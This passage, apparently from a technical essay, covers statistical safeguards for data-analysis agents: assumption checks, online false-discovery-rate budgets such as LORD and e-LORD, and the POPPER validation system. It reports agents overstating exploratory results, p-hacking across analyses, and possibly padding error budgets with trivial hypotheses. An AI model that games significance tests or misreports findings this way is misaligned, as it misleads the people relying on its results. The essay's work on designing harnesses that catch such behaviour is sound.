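Assumption checks also have the least power in small samples, where they matter most because a large departure from normality can distort the t-test. In simulations by Shamsudheen and Hennig with groups of 20 and 30, the Shapiro-Wilk test detected a moderately skewed distribution in only about 39% of samples.

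In a large sample, the checks detect departures from assumptions that are too small to matter. With 100,000 customers in each group, a test of equal variances would usually flag standard deviations that differ by 1%, which has no practical effect on the t-test. Data agents often work with tables of this size, so a guard that changes the method whenever p falls below 0.05 would do so in nearly every analysis.

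Correctly detecting that data are not normal can also lead to a worse analysis. When Rochon and colleagues compared exponential distributions with different means, Student's t-test detected the difference in 72% of cases with 30 observations per group. The two-stage procedure rejected normality, switched to the Mann-Whitney test and detected the difference in only 61%. Checking for normality did not show which test would work better on the data.

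### Robust methods by default

The usual response to these problems is to skip the check and always use a method that tolerates the likely violations. Delacre, Lakens and Leys (2017) argue for Welch's t-test as the default because it controls Type I errors better than Student's t-test when variances differ and performs almost as well when they are equal. The programming language R already uses Welch's test by default (Curtis, *Default t test in R is Welch's test, not Student's*).

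*Robust tests should be the default, not the backup* (Höfler, 2026) extends the argument to regression. Running a standard test and then a robust one when the data look odd produces two results, which tempts the analyst to pick the better one. Tea is open to this criticism because it reports every valid test. Höfler also considers the loss of efficiency small, since the Mann-Whitney test needs only about 5% more participants than the t-test for similar power when the data are normal.

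Höfler's example has two simulated groups of 30 from the same skewed distribution, with outliers in about 5% of the control group and 15% of the treated group. Least squares gives p = 0.012, while robust regression gives p = 0.307. Höfler treats the significant result as a false alarm, which is right if the outliers are faulty measurements. But if they are real responses, the treatment raises the true average by about 0.5, and no statistical method can determine which they are.

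Switching to a robust method can change the question being tested. The Mann-Whitney test examines whether values in one group tend to be larger, not whether the averages differ. A retailer who wants to know the effect on revenue needs the average, including the few customers who spend a great deal. If a guard replaces the t-test with the Mann-Whitney test here, the result may be valid without answering the retailer's question. The report should state that both the method and the question have changed.

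In the data supplement to *Why psychologists should not default to Welch's t-test*, de Winter confirms that Welch's test works well on normal data but finds that it produces too many false positives on skewed data. A small sample from a skewed distribution often contains none of the rare large values, so its average and variance are both too low. Welch's test uses that variance to estimate the uncertainty in the average, so it underestimates the uncertainty.

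Shamsudheen and Hennig compared fixed choices with a two-stage procedure that uses the Shapiro-Wilk test to choose between Welch's test and the Mann-Whitney test. The table gives the power of each for groups of 20 and 30:

| Distribution | Welch | Mann-Whitney | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92.2% | 90.8% | 92.2% |
| Heavy tails | 58.7% | 74.2% | 73.0% |
| Exponential | 66.1% | 51.5% | 51.5% |
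| Moderately skewed | 91.3% | 92.2% | 92.7% |

Neither fixed choice is best everywhere, and the two-stage procedure is usually close to the better one. Its Type I error rate was at most 5.3%. Shamsudheen and Hennig therefore consider much of the literature too pessimistic. They prove that a preliminary check can beat both fixed choices for an analyst who meets a mixture of datasets, if four conditions hold:

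- The standard test is clearly better when its assumptions hold.
- The alternative is clearly better when they fail.
- The check can tell the two situations apart.
- The result of the check is nearly independent of the results of both tests.

But the gain can be small. Their figures imply that, for a mixture of normal and heavy-tailed datasets, the two-stage procedure helps most when about 92% are normal. Its power is then 90.6%, compared with 89.4% for either test alone.

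Welch's test without a preliminary check seems the best default for a data agent comparing two averages, with an alternative chosen in advance for outcomes known to be heavily skewed. Overrides like DSFlow's make more sense where the wrong method fails badly, as K-means does on ring-shaped clusters. DSFlow also runs its regression diagnostics on the training rows only, so its error on held-out houses remains a fair measure of how well it predicts. The objection does apply to the confidence intervals DSFlow reports for the coefficients, and Nie and Chen did not test how often those intervals contain the true values.

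A software guard is easier to test than an analyst who decides after inspecting a few charts. Its rules are fixed, so developers can run the whole procedure on thousands of simulated datasets and measure its error rate. In a randomised experiment, they can also shuffle the treatment labels in the real data many times, repeat every step, including the check, and count how often the procedure finds an effect by chance.

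### Assumptions that the data cannot confirm

Independence is often more important than normality, and sometimes no diagnostic can check it. Suppose one hospital gives 100 patients a new treatment and another gives 100 patients the old one. The treatments are equally good, but conditions at each hospital raise or lower all its patients' results together, so the results of any two patients in the same hospital have a correlation of 0.05. The shared shift changes only each hospital's average, so the results within a hospital look independent. But the true standard error is 2.5 times the estimated one, and a t-test would give a significant result about 43% of the time.

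*Parameters not empirically identifiable or distinguishable, including correlation between Gaussian observations* (2021) explains why no check would help. Normally distributed data contain no information that distinguishes independent observations from equally correlated ones. A program can find some kinds of dependence if it knows the order of the rows or which rows belong together. For example, it could detect correlation within hospitals by comparing many hospitals, but not if there were only one hospital per treatment. Other dependence is clear from the design of the analysis, as with the overlapping folds in Sargsyan's original t-test.

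Diagnostics also can't rule out confounding. If the retailer sent the discount only to newsletter subscribers, who already bought more often, the two groups' spending would differ even if the discount had no effect. The spending data could satisfy every assumption of the t-test, and the difference in averages could be real without being caused by the discount. If the table doesn't record who subscribed, no calculation on it can reveal the problem. Diagnostics also can't establish whether the customers are representative or the recorded spending is accurate.

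Tea requires analysts to declare whether a study is experimental or observational. A data agent's harness could also require a record of how the rows were collected and who decided which customers got the discount. If that record is missing, the harness could let the agent report a difference between the groups but block the claim that the discount caused it.

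## Error budgets for a stream of hypotheses

A test whose assumptions all hold still gives a false positive in 5% of cases when there is no effect, and an agent can run thousands of tests in a night. Sargsyan gives the example of a research system that tests 2,000 hypotheses at the usual threshold of 0.05. Even if every hypothesis were false, the system would report about 100 discoveries. (A discovery here means any hypothesis that passes its test, whether or not the effect is real.)

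Agents may be prone to working this way. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) reports a computational biologist's experience of using the research agent of that name on genetic data. The agent often went straight to running large numbers of tests and emphasised the results that passed strict filters, instead of presenting the work as exploratory.

An error budget limits the share of discoveries that are false across the whole stream. The threshold for each test depends on how many tests came before it and which of them produced discoveries.

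### Why the usual correction does not fit

The standard way to control the false discovery rate (FDR) is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure from 1995. For N hypotheses and a target of 5%, it works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05 × 1/N, the next with 0.05 × 2/N, and so on.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is within its limit, and report that hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values.

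This procedure suits an agent that writes down all its hypotheses before testing any. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case, a pipeline that looks for differences between a language model and an altered version of it. One model proposes a difference for each group of prompts, and the pipeline tests the proposals on held-out prompts. It then applies the procedure to all the p-values from a dataset at once.

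Most agents choose their next hypothesis after seeing the last result, so they need a decision on each hypothesis before the later p-values exist. They could rerun the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure after every test, but *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) points out that this can repeatedly change past decisions. Suppose the first two p-values are 0.02 and 0.04. At a 5% false discovery rate, the limits are 0.025 and 0.05, so both hypotheses count as discoveries. If the third p-value is 0.6, the limits become 0.017, 0.033 and 0.05, and both discoveries disappear, though the agent may already have designed its third experiment around them.

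Another option is to divide the 5% in advance, with half for the first test, a quarter for the second and so on. The analyst doesn't need to know anything about later tests, but the tenth test gets a threshold of only 0.00005. Javanmard and Montanari (2016), in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance*, note that such a scheme makes late discoveries very unlikely.

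### A budget that discoveries refill

In 2008 the statisticians Foster and Stine proposed an error budget that can grow again. The analyst starts with a small allowance for error, uses some of it on each test and gains more with each discovery. Robertson and colleagues explain that the budget can grow because the FDR is a share of all discoveries, so each new discovery leaves room for more false ones later. For example, a report with 20 findings can include one false finding and still be 95% correct.

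Sargsyan's system uses a version called LORD (levels based on recent discovery), which Javanmard and Montanari introduced. The threshold for test number t is:

threshold(t) = γ(t) × W₀ + (α − W₀) × [γ(t − τ₁) + γ(t − τ₂) + …]

Here α is the target FDR, W₀ is the initial budget, and τ₁, τ₂, … are the positions of earlier discoveries. The γ values are fixed fractions that add up to 1 over an endless stream and determine how quickly the budget is used up. Sargsyan uses γ(j) = 0.0772 × log(max(j, 2)) / (j × e^√(log j)), which gives 0.0535 for j = 1 and 0.0116 for j = 2. The first term of the threshold distributes the initial budget across tests. The second distributes the rewards of α − W₀ from earlier discoveries, with the largest portion of each reward going to the test right after the discovery.

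In Sargsyan's worked example, an agent proposes five ways to improve a classifier. The target is 0.05 and the initial budget 0.005, so each discovery earns 0.045. The first two steps are:

1. There are no earlier discoveries, so the threshold is 0.0535 × 0.005 = 0.00027. The p-value is 0.00009, which counts as a discovery.
2. The threshold is 0.0116 × 0.005 + 0.0535 × 0.045 = 0.00247. The p-value is 0.048, so the hypothesis fails, although it would have passed at 0.05.

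Without the first discovery, the second threshold would have been only 0.00006. It falls to 0.00057 for the third test, which succeeds, and rises to 0.00290 for the fourth. (Sargsyan chose these p-values to illustrate the method. They are not experimental results.)

Because of these changes, the order of the tests matters. Javanmard and Montanari found that when real effects are rare, an online procedure can detect more of them than batch methods if the most promising hypotheses come first. An agent could benefit by ranking its hypotheses before testing them.

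### Accounting the agent cannot skip

Bioconductor's R package *onlineFDR* (2022) already provides LORD and several related methods as functions. Sargsyan objects that an agent has to choose to call them. It might instead compare a p-value with 0.05, or pass only its most promising p-values to the package.

In Sargsyan's system, the controlling program is written in Haskell, a language with strict rules about how functions fit together. It has a single function for testing a hypothesis, which does the following:

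1. It reads the current state, which includes the budget, the positions of earlier discoveries and the number of tests so far.
2. It runs the experiment in the harness and receives a p-value.
3. It computes the threshold from the state and returns the decision together with an updated state.
4. It checks that the number of tests has gone up by exactly one. If so, it saves the new state. Otherwise the whole run stops.

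The program computes each decision and the amount of error budget that decision uses in the same calculation, so it cannot produce one without the other. The agent cannot choose its own threshold.

Crashes may leave a gap in the error accounting. If the agent's code crashes, the system treats the hypothesis as having no result and moves on to the next one. This is harmless if crashes are unrelated to the results, but if a model's prediction code could crash whenever it did badly on the held-out rows, those unsuccessful tests would go uncounted.

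An error budget also counts each hypothesis once, however many ways an agent analysed it. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) measured the effect of trying several analyses. Eleven language models each analysed 240 experiments from which the researchers had removed the treatment effect. Over ten rounds, a model tried different ways of adjusting the estimate and saw the p-value each time. Depending on the model, 9.6 to 12.5% of the final results were false positives, instead of the expected 5%. When the model had to commit to each round's analysis before that round's data arrived, the rate was 5.4 to 7.9%.

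If an agent searched like this and then passed its final p-value to onlineFDR, the software would compute the threshold correctly, but the p-value itself would be wrong. Sargsyan's harness avoids this by running one fixed test on rows the agent has not used.

### What the computer has proved

Sargsyan also formalised the argument for LORD in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The proof relies on four conditions:

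| Condition | How the system meets it |
|---|---|
| If there is no effect, the p-value falls below any number x with probability x | Sargsyan assumes this, with support from simulations of the permutation test |
| Each threshold depends only on earlier results | The structure of the Haskell program ensures it |
| If there is no effect, the p-value is independent of earlier results | Each hypothesis has its own slice of held-out data |
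| The thresholds stay within the budget | Proofs cover both exact arithmetic and the computer's rounded arithmetic |

The machine-checked results are:

- The LORD thresholds never add up to more than α times the number of discoveries, or α if there are none.
- LORD, as the system runs it, controls the marginal FDR. This is the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of all discoveries.
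- The FDR itself stays at or below α if the thresholds do not respond to earlier discoveries.
- Rounding errors never push a threshold above the remaining budget in up to 10,000 tests, given a small safety margin that Sargsyan's settings meet. This proof uses SPARK, a programming language for verified software.

The system uses LORD with thresholds that rise after discoveries. A computer has not checked that LORD controls the false discovery rate (FDR) in this case, so Sargsyan relies on Javanmard and Montanari's pen-and-paper proof.

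The marginal FDR is not always a good substitute for the FDR. Suppose half of an agent's projects each produce one finding, which is false, and the other half each produce 99 findings, all real. The average project has 50 findings, of which 0.5 are false, so the marginal FDR is 1%. The FDR is 50%, because all findings are false in half of the projects and none are false in the other half. Robertson and colleagues note that the two rates have been very similar in some simulations, but that this does not hold in general.

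The Lean proofs also require the number of tests to be fixed in advance, so they don't cover an agent that keeps testing until its report looks good.

### The cost in lost discoveries

Sargsyan simulated a stream of 2,000 hypotheses, of which 200 were real effects, and repeated this 100 times with a target FDR of 5%:

| | Threshold of 0.05 for every test | LORD |
|---|---|---|
| False discovery rate | 41% | 1.1% |
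| Power | 64% | 29% |
| Real effects found, out of 200 | 128 | 58 |
| False findings | About 90 | Fewer than 1 |

LORD removes nearly all of the 90 false findings but also loses 70 real ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the findings will be used. If a cheap follow-up experiment can check each one, a list of 218 with 90 errors may be more useful than a list of 58 that are almost all correct. But if the longer list goes straight into a report, about two in five of its findings will be wrong and readers can't tell which.

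Some of the loss occurs because LORD is conservative and used only about a fifth of the error rate it was allowed. The γ fractions shrink so slowly that the first 10,000 add up to just 0.384. In a stream of 2,000 tests, LORD therefore allocates most of each reward to tests that never take place.

The p-values in the simulation follow a known distribution, so we can calculate that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, applied at the end, would have found about 79 real effects and four false ones. Of the 70 lost effects, about 49 therefore result from controlling the FDR with the standard method, and about 21 from deciding immediately with this particular schedule. If the number of tests is known in advance, an analyst could reduce the second loss by using fractions that add up to 1 by the last test.

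A later version, LORD++, adds the full α to the error budget for every discovery after the first. According to *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018), its thresholds are never lower than those of the version Sargsyan uses. With this simulation's settings, the amount added would rise only from 0.045 to 0.05, so the gain would be modest.

### Correct accounting with an invalid test

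Sargsyan's first case study, on the small wine dataset, shows what happens when the p-values are wrong. The original harness used a t-test with a false positive rate of 37%, which gave three of the five proposed improvements p-values between 0.00004 and 0.00009. All three passed the LORD thresholds, so the system would have reported three discoveries even though it had tracked its error budget correctly. The permutation test on separate held-out rows gave the same three proposals p-values of 0.25, 1.0 and 0.125, and none passed.

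Robertson and colleagues describe how errors in the p-values carry over to the guaranteed FDR. If a test's false positive rate is at most 20% higher than it should be at every threshold, the guaranteed FDR rises by 20%, from 5% to 6%. The t-test's rate was more than seven times what it should be at the 0.05 threshold alone, so the same reasoning could guarantee an FDR of 37% at best.

The permutation test was valid here, but it had very little power. One of the three proposals was to rescale the columns, which Sargsyan says does help on this dataset. The test gives a p-value of 0.25 if the two models differ on only two rows and the new one is right on both. To pass the threshold of 0.00029, the new model would have needed at least 12 such rows. The dataset has only 178 wines, so a discovery was almost impossible.

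The second case study used 6,000 artificial points and an initial budget of 0.025. The hypotheses concerned the classifier's kernel, which determines the shapes of boundary it can draw between classes:

| Test | Proposed change | Real improvement? | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RBF kernel | Yes | 0.00005 | 0.00134 |
| 2 | Polynomial kernel | Yes | 0.0008 | 0.00163 |
| 3 | Refitted linear model | No | 1.00 | 0.00188 |
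| 4 | Tuned RBF kernel | Yes | 0.00005 | 0.00074 |
| 5 | Negligible change of setting | No | 1.00 | 0.00197 |

All three real improvements passed, but the polynomial kernel passed partly because of when it was tested. If the first test had failed, the second threshold would have been 0.00029, and the polynomial kernel would have failed too. With the same p-value, it would also have narrowly failed if it had been tested fourth. Two agents with identical evidence can therefore reach different conclusions if they test their ideas in a different order.

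### Easy discoveries that pay for doubtful ones

A run of early successes can also make later tests too lenient. *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (2017) calls this piggybacking. In its simulation, most of the first 1,000 hypotheses are real effects and most of the next 1,000 are not. LORD++ starts the second half with a large error budget and makes a burst of false discoveries. The overall FDR can still remain low because many of the earlier discoveries were real. A modified version reduces the weight of past discoveries by 1% with each new test, which smooths out most of the burst with little loss of power.

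An agent could cause the same problem deliberately or by accident. It might test whether customers who order more often also spend more, along with dozens of other hypotheses that are obviously true. Each success would add to the error budget for more speculative tests. The report could then meet its 5% target even if most of its few interesting findings were false. Software that tracks the budget can't identify trivial hypotheses, so a person would have to decide which hypotheses may enter the stream.

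### Tests that share data

LORD's guarantee needs independent p-values, so Sargsyan gives each hypothesis its own slice of data. If an agent tests all its ideas on one customer table, the results depend on each other. Several newer methods allow for this dependence by replacing p-values with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence for an effect, and its expected value is at most 1 when there is no effect. A hypothesis passes if its e-value is at least 1 divided by the threshold.

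The simplest of these methods is e-LOND. Its threshold is the target FDR times γ(t) times one more than the number of discoveries so far. It controls the FDR however the tests depend on each other, but it is strict. With a target of 10% and γ(t) = 1/(t(t + 1)), an agent that has made three discoveries in nine tests would need an e-value of at least 275 in the tenth.

*e-GAI* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework that allocates the error budget more flexibly. In its e-LORD method, each test uses an amount of the budget equal to its threshold divided by one more than the number of discoveries so far. Discoveries don't refill the budget, but they reduce the amount that later tests use. After nine discoveries, a test uses a tenth of what it would have used at the same threshold with none. The share of the remaining budget given to each test grows after a test with no discovery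 and shrinks after a discovery.

Zhang and colleagues tried the methods on half-hourly counts of taxi passengers in New York, to flag unusual periods such as Thanksgiving and a snowstorm. With a target of 10%, e-LOND flagged 33 points, two of them outside the known events. The two new methods, e-LORD and e-SAFFRON, flagged 47 and 46 points, each with four outside. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the data were independent after they removed trends and seasonal patterns, so this example does not test the methods on dependent data. Their simulations did include dependent data, and e-LORD and e-SAFFRON kept to the target there with much higher power than e-LOND.

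e-LORD's guarantee requires each e-value to have an expected value of at most 1 given all earlier decisions, if there is no effect. This can hold for new data that arrive over time, even if they depend on earlier data. It will often fail for repeated tests on the same rows, because an earlier discovery reveals something about the rows that the next test will use.

*Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2026) improves e-LOND without this restriction. The paper mentions language-model agents that generate and test hypotheses in turn as one reason for the work. Its first method, online e-closure, considers every set of hypotheses that might be the false ones. For each set, it calculates what share of the reported findings would be wrong if exactly those hypotheses were false. It allows a new discovery only if the combined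 evidence against each set is at least that share divided by the target FDR. One of the sets must contain exactly the false hypotheses, and the evidence against that set has an expected value of at most 1, so the expected share of false findings can't exceed the target.

Their second method, donation, applies surplus evidence from earlier tests to later ones. If a discovery's e-value was much larger than its threshold required, some of the surplus can help a later hypothesis. On the taxi data, e-LOND made 8 discoveries within the known events, e-closure made 10 and donation made 16. (Zhang and colleagues got far more discoveries from e-LOND on the same data, presumably with different settings, so the two studies' counts are not comparable.) With 3,000 hypotheses, donation takes milliseconds, while e-closure takes on the order of an hour.

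Both methods control the expected value of the highest share of false findings that the report ever reaches. This guarantee holds even if an agent stops when its report looks best, a case that Sargsyan's proofs don't cover. Xu and colleagues did not test either method with an agent.

*Safe, Always-Valid Alpha-Investing Rules For Doubly Sequential Online Inference* (Yao, Sun and Gang, 2025) deals with many experiments that are still collecting data, such as a company's comparisons of web pages. Under its rules, each experiment can end with a winner, continue or be dropped without a conclusion. A discovery in one experiment immediately frees error budget for the others still running.

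### Deciding at the end

An agent with a fixed amount of computing time may not need to decide on each hypothesis immediately. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that look for patterns in the behaviour of other AI models, such as whether an image generator draws cats of one colour too often. Agents that relied on their own judgment instead of statistical tests had false discovery rates of about 40 to 95%. The paper estimated these rates by trying to replicate each finding with 100 new queries.

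They then let the agents use half of their queries to find hypotheses and the other half to test them. At the end, a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for e-values selected the findings. This lowered the FDR to around the 10% target, although it stayed higher on some tasks. With the same number of queries, the agents made 36% fewer true discoveries on average.

The procedure becomes stricter as the number of planned hypotheses grows. An agent that plans for 100 hypotheses but tests only 50 must meet a standard of evidence twice as strict as necessary. Madras and colleagues therefore developed DISCO, which uses the number of hypotheses the agent actually tested. DISCO made more true discoveries than the other methods with an FDR guarantee and kept the FDR within the 10% target.

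When the agent chooses its next hypothesis, the standard form of DISCO shows it only a rough category for the evidence on each earlier hypothesis, never the target model's outputs. If the agent saw more, the number of hypotheses it tested could depend on the details of the results, and the guarantee would fail.

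## Anytime-valid tests of a single hypothesis

An error budget covers a stream of hypotheses with one test each. An agent may also run several tests of a single claim and decide after each one whether to continue. If it runs up to five independent tests of a false claim and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, it will declare an effect in about 23% of cases (1 − 0.95⁵), although each test has a Type I error rate of 5%.

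An anytime-valid test keeps its error guarantee even if the agent looks at each result before deciding whether to stop. The methods in this section do this with e-values.

### Evidence as winnings

An e-value averages at most 1 when there is no effect. Madras and colleagues explain it as a bet, following Ramdas and Wang's *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024). The agent starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that there is no effect. Each e-value is the factor by which the agent's money grows or shrinks, so the product of the e-values is the total evidence.

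Stopping early therefore does not inflate the error rate. Suppose 1,000 agents each start with $1, investigate a false claim, and stop as soon as they have $10. Every bet is at best fair, and no stopping rule can turn fair bets into an average profit. On average, the agents therefore finish with at most $1,000 in total, so at most 100 of them reach $10. In general, an agent that accepts a claim only when its evidence reaches 1/α has a Type I error rate of at most α, so a threshold of 10 limits the rate to 10%.

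Statistical software usually returns p-values, which an agent can convert with a formula that Vovk and Wang (2019) discuss in *E-values*:

e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

The analyst fixes κ between 0 and 1 in advance. With κ = 1/2, the formula becomes e = 1/(2√p). If there is no effect, a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average of e is exactly 1.

| p-value | 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |
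|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-value (κ = 1/2) | 0.5 | 1 | 2.2 | 5 | 10 | 50 |

Being free to stop at any time means that a single test needs stronger evidence. At an error rate of 10%, it must reach p = 0.0025 to reject the null hypothesis, whereas an ordinary test needs only p = 0.10. Weaker results can still be enough when combined. Three independent tests with p = 0.05 give a combined e-value of 11.2, which exceeds the threshold of 10.

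### POPPER

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system on this principle and named it POPPER after the philosopher Karl Popper. It takes a claim in plain English, such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of Interleukin-2" (a protein that immune cells use as a signal). No single calculation can test such a claim, so POPPER tests its consequences, one per round:

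1. A design agent proposes a test, with a specific statement that should be true if the main claim is false. It sees the names and descriptions of the data columns and the earlier p-values, but not the data.
2. A relevance checker, also a language model, scores the proposal from 0.1 to 1. If the score is too low, the design agent has to propose another test.
3. An execution agent writes and runs the code and returns a p-value.
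4. A program converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the evidence so far. POPPER accepts the claim if the result reaches 1/α. Otherwise it starts another round, until it has used up its allowance of tests.

For ZAP70, Huang and colleagues report the p-values and the accumulated evidence, but not κ. Their figures fit κ = 1/2:

| Round | What the test looked for | p-value | e-value | Evidence so far |
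|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical contact with proteins in the Interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Activity that rises and falls with genes in that pathway | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Shared genetic variants | None (test failed) | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 4 | Rare variants linked to immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.7 |

The published total is 30.78, and rounding of the p-values explains the small difference. The total fits only if the failed third test counts as p = 1; without that penalty it would be about 61. The published algorithm leaves failed tests out of the evidence, but in the record of another run, on the gene LCP2, the execution agent returns p = 1 by default for a test it could not perform. This default is safer because it prevents code that crashes whenever the results are bad from improving the total.

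If the evidence never reaches the threshold, POPPER's instructions require the final summary to label the claim false, even though the tests have only given it too little support and haven't refuted it. A failed prediction at most halves the evidence, and a later success can outweigh several failures. In the LCP2 run, two tests with p = 1 reduced the evidence to 0.25, a third raised it to 0.41, and a fourth with p = 0.00008 raised it to 22.7.

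The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- **Implication.** If the main claim is false, the statement of no effect in every test must be true.
- **Valid evidence at each step.** Each e-value must have an expected value of at most 1 given the data from earlier rounds. The language model's training must also be independent of the data.
- **Honest stopping.** The decision to stop may depend only on results so far.

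The program takes care of the third assumption. The other two depend largely on the judgment of language models.

### Results on shuffled data

Huang and colleagues published their experiments in February 2025 and ran them mostly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the error rates describe models that are now old. They used 86 published findings from DiscoveryBench, which covers fields from sociology to engineering, and two sets of 20 claims about genes. The gene claims came from a laboratory screen that had switched genes on and off. To create false claims, they shuffled columns of the data, which breaks the links between the columns.

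The table shows averages over five runs with an error target of 0.10. "Gene claims" are those about Interleukin-2.

| Method | Error, DiscoveryBench | Error, gene claims | Power, DiscoveryBench | Power, gene claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent that judges for itself (ReAct) | 0.078 | 0.000 | 0.383 | 0.010 |
| Coding agent with a critic (Self-Refine) | 0.117 | 0.100 | 0.476 | 0.183 |
| POPPER with Fisher's method | 0.311 | 0.264 | 0.741 | 0.800 |
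| POPPER with e-values estimated by the model | 0.152 | 0.016 | 0.428 | 0.185 |
| POPPER without the relevance checker | 0.134 | 0.340 | 0.610 | 0.897 |
| POPPER | 0.103 | 0.082 | 0.638 | 0.580 |

The ordinary coding agents rarely accepted any claim about genes, whether true or false. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values from independent tests, does not account for early stopping. Letting the model estimate the strength of the evidence directly also did badly. In the talk *POPPER*, Jin (2025) explained that the team asks for p-values because current models are good at computing p-values but not e-values.

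On the gene claims, removing the relevance checker raised the error rate from 0.082 to 0.340 and power from 0.580 to 0.897. The checker may therefore block many useful tests along with the misleading ones, though some of the extra power must come from accepting claims for bad reasons.

POPPER's measured error rates were close to the 10% target, at 10.3% on DiscoveryBench and 8.2% on the gene claims. If every p-value were valid and independent of the others, the rule with κ = 1/2 would accept a false claim in only about 1% of cases with up to three tests, the limit on DiscoveryBench, and about 1.8% with up to five, the limit on the gene claims. Most of the false positives must therefore have come from faulty tests rather than chance. The total still stayed near 10% because the conversion from p-values is so cautious that chance alone produces few false positives.

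That room is not always enough. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, the same procedure had an error rate of 0.230 on DiscoveryBench and 0.780 on the gene claims. With o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, the rates were 0.091 and 0.031. Newer models would presumably make fewer mistakes, but the guarantee depends partly on which model is used.

#### Comparison with experts

Huang and colleagues also gave 18 of the gene claims, half of them true, to nine people with training in computational biology. Each person assessed two claims with the same data. POPPER took about a tenth of the time and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests.

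There were too few results to show that the two were equally accurate. According to Jin's slides, both confirmed 66.7% of the true claims, and their error rates were 11.1% and 22.2%, a difference of one false claim out of nine. One error in nine is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from below 1% to 48%. Two of the nine participants said they were beginners at analysing genetic data.

### Does each test follow from the claim?

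The fourth test of LCP2, which decided the result, checked whether the gene is more active in immune tissues than elsewhere. The design agent reasoned that a gene that doesn't regulate Interleukin-2 need not be more active there. But it might be more active there for another reason, so the test could succeed even if the main claim were false. In a run on another gene, RAB39A, the design agent considered the same kind of test and rejected it for this reason.

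The relevance checker gave the LCP2 test 0.8 and let it through, although the test need not come out negative if the claim is false. The checker's instructions don't include that requirement. They cover how strong the evidence would be, how closely it relates to the mechanism and how well it would predict the answer, and a test can score well on all three without meeting the requirement.

Three of the researchers rated 90 proposed tests on the same scale. They considered 77% strongly relevant, while the checker considered about 85% strongly relevant, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.55. This suggests that the checker is somewhat lenient. The comparison doesn't establish how often the tests satisfy the first assumption, because the researchers used the same questions as the checker.

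The experiment with shuffled data can't establish this either. Shuffling removes the gene's real activity pattern, so the test of immune tissues would usually come out negative, as it should. In real data, many genes are active in immune cells without regulating Interleukin-2, and the test would often come out positive for them. A harder experiment would use the original data and take its false claims from genes that had no effect in the laboratory screen.

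Prior knowledge makes this problem worse. A language model has probably read that LCP2 is active in immune cells, so it can choose a test that is likely to succeed. Hiding the data from the design agent doesn't prevent this. Such knowledge would mainly help the agent find real effects sooner if the test followed from the claim, but here it could help the agent find impressive evidence for the wrong statement.

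### Several tests on one table

 Multiplying e-values is valid only if each new bet is fair given the data from earlier rounds. Jin's slides therefore list "Data is not reused" among the conditions for a valid e-value. The published record for another gene, GRAP2, breaks this condition, because all four of its tests use one table of gene activity in human tissues:

| Round | Test | p-value | Evidence so far |
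|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correlation between GRAP2 and Interleukin-2 across tissues | 0.031 | 2.84 |
| 2 | Whether the two genes are active in the same tissues | 0.183 | 3.32 |
| 3 | The correlation after adjusting for general gene activity | 0.028 | 9.91 |
| 4 | The correlation compared with those of 500 random genes | 0.056 | 20.94 |

Rounds 1, 3 and 4 examine nearly the same correlation. If it is high by chance in the first round, it will probably be high in the others too, and POPPER will count one coincidence three times. The design agent checks for redundant tests, but it accepted these because their methods differed.

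In the extreme case, an agent repeats one test on the same data five times. It then accepts a false claim whenever the p-value is below about 0.10, so the error rate rises from 1.8% to 10%, the most that POPPER's threshold of 10 is meant to allow. At a threshold of 20, meant to limit errors to 5%, the rate would be 7.5%. As the number of repeats grows, the rate would approach 25% at either threshold.

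Giving each test its own slice of data, as Sargsyan does, would solve the problem if there were enough rows, but this table has only a few dozen tissues. Another option is to average the e-values, since the average of a fixed number of e-values is a valid e-value however strongly they depend on each other. For GRAP2 the average is about 2.3, far below 10.

*Concordance Plausibility Check for Intervention-Conditioned Human Digital Twins* (2026) proposes recording which pieces of evidence share data, assumptions or literature, then repeating the assessment, leaving out each shared source in turn. If no usable evidence remains, the evidence doesn't count as independent support. No usable evidence would remain for GRAP2 under this rule, since every test relies on the same table.

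### Misread p-values

Huang and colleagues had o1 classify 128 runs that reached the wrong conclusion, and people agreed with 93% of the 30 labels they checked. The most common problem was a misread p-value (35.9%), followed by tests that were too weak to be useful (28.1%), tests that did not follow from the claim (17.2%) and faulty code or methods (8.6%). The runs include both missed effects and false positives, so we can't tell from the percentages which problem causes the most false positives.

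In the run on RAB39A, POPPER accepted a false claim because the execution agent misread one test. The third test was supposed to check whether genetic variants near the gene affect immune traits related to Interleukin-2. The agent instead looked up variants that affect the activity of RAB39A itself in a type of white blood cell. It reported p = 2.8 × 10⁻¹³, which became an e-value of about 940,000. The first two tests had a combined e-value of 1.07, and correctly multiplying the two values gave a total of about one million, enough for POPPER to accept the claim.

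A developer could limit such damage by capping each e-value at, say, 5. A cap can only lower the expected value, so the guarantee still holds, and no claim could pass on one test alone. The claim about RAB39A would have finished at 5.4 and failed. The cap would also have blocked the true claim about LCP2, which depended on a single strong result.

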